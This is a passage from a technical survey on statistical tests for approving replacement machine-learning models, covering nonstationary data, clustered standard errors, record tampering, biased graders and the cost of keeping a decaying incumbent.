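SPIN stayed near the permitted rate, though slightly above it at the two higher speeds. The ordinary test did worst when change was slow. Fast change makes the estimates noisier, which widens the bounds, so the test keeps the original policy more often. When change is slow, the bounds stay narrow even though the average is misleading, so a team whose users change only gradually still can't dismiss the problem.

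Forecasting reduces the average improvement when nothing changes. In the stable version, SPIN's average improvement was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. With slow change, SPIN did better, averaging 0.28 compared with 0.12.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) offer a narrower guarantee. They find a region of a policy's parameters that is certified safe on the original task, then keep every later update inside that region. The certificate covers only the distribution of the demonstration data, so it is not evidence of how the policy will behave in new conditions.

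### Limiting the average loss

An approval policy can also do without an error rate. Feng (2021), in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, argues that hypothesis tests control the error rate over a series of updates only if the data are stationary. The proposed policies limit the average loss over the whole period instead. They rely on medical software that can decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a human expert, at a fixed cost c. The guarantee is

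expected average loss ≤ c + ε,

where ε is again a margin chosen in advance.

The method runs several approval strategies side by side. One refers every patient, another approves every update, and others use repeated t-tests or more cautious rules. After each batch of labelled cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss) and rescales the weights. With λ = 1.6, a typical value in the simulations, if one strategy's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by about 15% per batch. The deployed software combines the strategies' choices according to these weights.

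The guarantee requires a known limit on how far any model's expected loss can move from its recent average. Within that limit, the approvals themselves can cause the change. In one simulation in the preprint *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, the population shifted whenever the t-test strategy approved an update. That strategy did badly there but well on stable populations, while a cautious strategy did the reverse. A version of the method with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four simulated settings.

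The guarantee was loose in the simulations. They set c to the initial model's loss and ε to 0.6 times c, which allowed an average loss 60% above the initial model's. The method also needs correct labels for every batch. Because it limits only the average loss over time, it can still approve a bad model.

### Related observations

Clustered tasks can make a confidence interval far too narrow, as the simulations by Hong and colleagues described earlier showed. Survey statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

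design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the average number of tasks per cluster and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same cluster. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example are 20 questions on each of 50 passages, and the paired differences have a correlation of 0.3 within a passage. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the data carry about as much information as 149 independent tasks. The standard error rises from 0.94 points to 2.4, and the lower bound falls from +1.4 to −1.0, so the test now abstains. Any correlation above about 0.14 would have reversed the approval.

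The design effect depends on the correlation between paired differences within a passage, which may be much lower than the correlation between scores. If a passage is hard for both models, the difficulty cancels out of the difference. Using more passages with fewer questions on each also reduces the design effect. With 500 passages and two questions on each, it would be only 1.3.

The team doesn't have to know ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the data. For paired differences, an equivalent form is

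SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of ( Σ within the cluster of (D − D̄) )².

The standard error grows if the differences within a cluster tend to deviate from the overall mean in the same direction, because those deviations add up to a large sum. If the differences are unrelated, it stays close to the ordinary standard error.

This formula needs many clusters, even if each contains many tasks. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and puts the true error rate of a 5% test at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. With 50 clusters, clustered 95% intervals contained the true value in 91 to 95% of runs in simulations by Hong and colleagues. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation below a few hundred data points. If the clusters are independent and of equal size, a team can get an exact guarantee by using each cluster's average difference as one observation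 in a Hoeffding or betting test.

An error can also affect every observation, in which case no cluster formula reveals it. Xu and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice on 200 math problems, using its most likely answer each time. On the second run, it missed nine problems it had solved on the first and solved six it had missed. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time instead of in batches reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%. If the incumbent's recorded answers came from a different server setup, part of the observed gain may come from the setup. Rerunning the frozen incumbent through the candidate's pipeline measures that part.

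### Corrupted records

Records can be wrong because of a faulty sensor, a badly transcribed note or deliberate tampering. When paired differences lie between −1 and 1, replacing one record in 1,000 changes the average by at most 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Tests on logged data are more sensitive to bad records because a single record can have a very large importance weight.

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) measures this fragility with a number α. It considers an attacker who knows the test and adds a fixed number of false records to get a harmful policy approved. A test is secure with constant α if raising its performance floor by α keeps the probability of approving a harmful policy below δ, whatever records the attacker adds. A smaller α means a more robust test. Every test is secure with an infinite α, since no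 policy can pass an infinitely high floor.

One study applied two tests based on Hoeffding's inequality to a small grid problem and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine records each. Adding a single false record was enough to make one test approve a worse policy. The other test withstood more, but failed with 49, or 3.2% of the data.

Their fix caps the importance weights, which limits the influence of any one record. In the diabetes simulation, a strict cap raised the number of false records needed from 1 to 65. The team has to supply an upper limit on the number of corrupt records, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. A strict cap also reduces the test's power, as with the capped returns described earlier. Ozisik and Thomas add that such guarantees do not replace medical oversight.

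### A score that misses the harm

A test can estimate the difference in scores accurately and still approve a harmful replacement if the grading is biased. Suppose an automatic grader accepts persuasive mistakes, and the candidate makes more of them than the incumbent. The candidate scores 3 points higher than the incumbent with this grader, but would score 1 point lower if experts graded the answers. With a million tasks, the lower bound on the gain would be very close to +3, so the test would approve a candidate that is worse than the incumbent.

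To correct for this, experts can regrade both models' answers on a random sample of the tasks. The average difference between the expert and automatic gains, here about −4 points, estimates the correction needed for the grader's bias. The team then adds a lower bound on this correction to the lower bound on the graded gain, using half of δ for each bound. This works only for harms that the experts can recognise in the answers, and it does not account for tasks missing from the benchmark.

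A single score may also be too narrow. Feng's policies control one measure, but the preprint notes that practice requires several, such as sensitivity, specificity and performance in different subgroups. As with slices, a team can require a pass on every measure and test each at the full δ. But adding requirements reduces power, and some requirements conflict. Giguere and colleagues point out that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. A team that insists on all of them may create a test that no candidate can pass, so it needs to decide with experts and the people affected which harms matter most.

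### When keeping the incumbent is the worse choice

Abstaining keeps the incumbent in place, so it is never less safe than the incumbent, however the population changes. If the change makes the incumbent less safe, abstaining becomes less safe too.

Feng's preprint gives two examples of models that became less accurate over time because they were not updated. The average loss of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over about ten years. Another model, which predicted Yelp ratings from review text, had an average error of 0.85 stars at the start and 1.15 at the end. The assumed loss for declining to predict was 1, so by the end it would have been better not to use the Yelp model.

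On the hospital data, approving every retrained model without a test gave an average loss of 0.075, while the repeated t-tests and Feng's method stayed around 0.08. The updates happened to be good, and the preprint still calls blind approval too risky. But the result shows that caution about replacing a model can increase loss when the current model is decaying.

Delay does more harm if the incumbent was harmful from the start. Suppose it makes a serious error in 4% of cases and the candidate does so in 2%. With 10,000 cases a month, each month's delay causes 200 avoidable serious errors. The usual argument for a strict δ, that a false approval does more damage than a missed improvement, is much weaker here.

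A team can also test against a fixed external standard. Hong and colleagues include such a test, which approves a model if the lower bound on its own score is above a required level. The comparison with the incumbent protects against regressions, while the standard prevents a bad model from being approved because the incumbent is also bad. The team has to run the incumbent's test on current data and repeat it as the population changes.

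In the running example, suppose the incumbent passes 73% of tasks and the candidate 76%. Since the team might deploy either model, it tests each one against the standard at a 2.5% error level, half of the total 5%. The lower bounds on the pass rates are 70.2% for the incumbent and 73.4% for the candidate. The margins of error are wider than in the paired test because task difficulty no longer cancels out.

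| Required pass rate | Models shown to meet it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | both | deploy the candidate, which also passed the paired test |
| 72% | candidate only | deploy the candidate |
| 75% | neither | use a third option |

At 75%, the candidate may still meet the standard, since its observed rate is above that standard. The team can test more tasks, but it must act in the meantime. It could withdraw the system, restrict it to cases where it meets the standard, or refer cases to people. For this reason, Feng's family of policies includes withdrawing approval.

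Seldonian algorithms count "No Solution Found" as an acceptable output. This is reasonable if the output leads to a harmless alternative, but not if it leaves a harmful incumbent model running. The third option, such as relying on human experts or withdrawing the tool, needs its own evidence, because experts also make mistakes and withdrawing a diagnostic tool may leave some patients with no diagnosis. If every option falls below the standard, the team has to choose the least harmful one, and neither test was designed for that.
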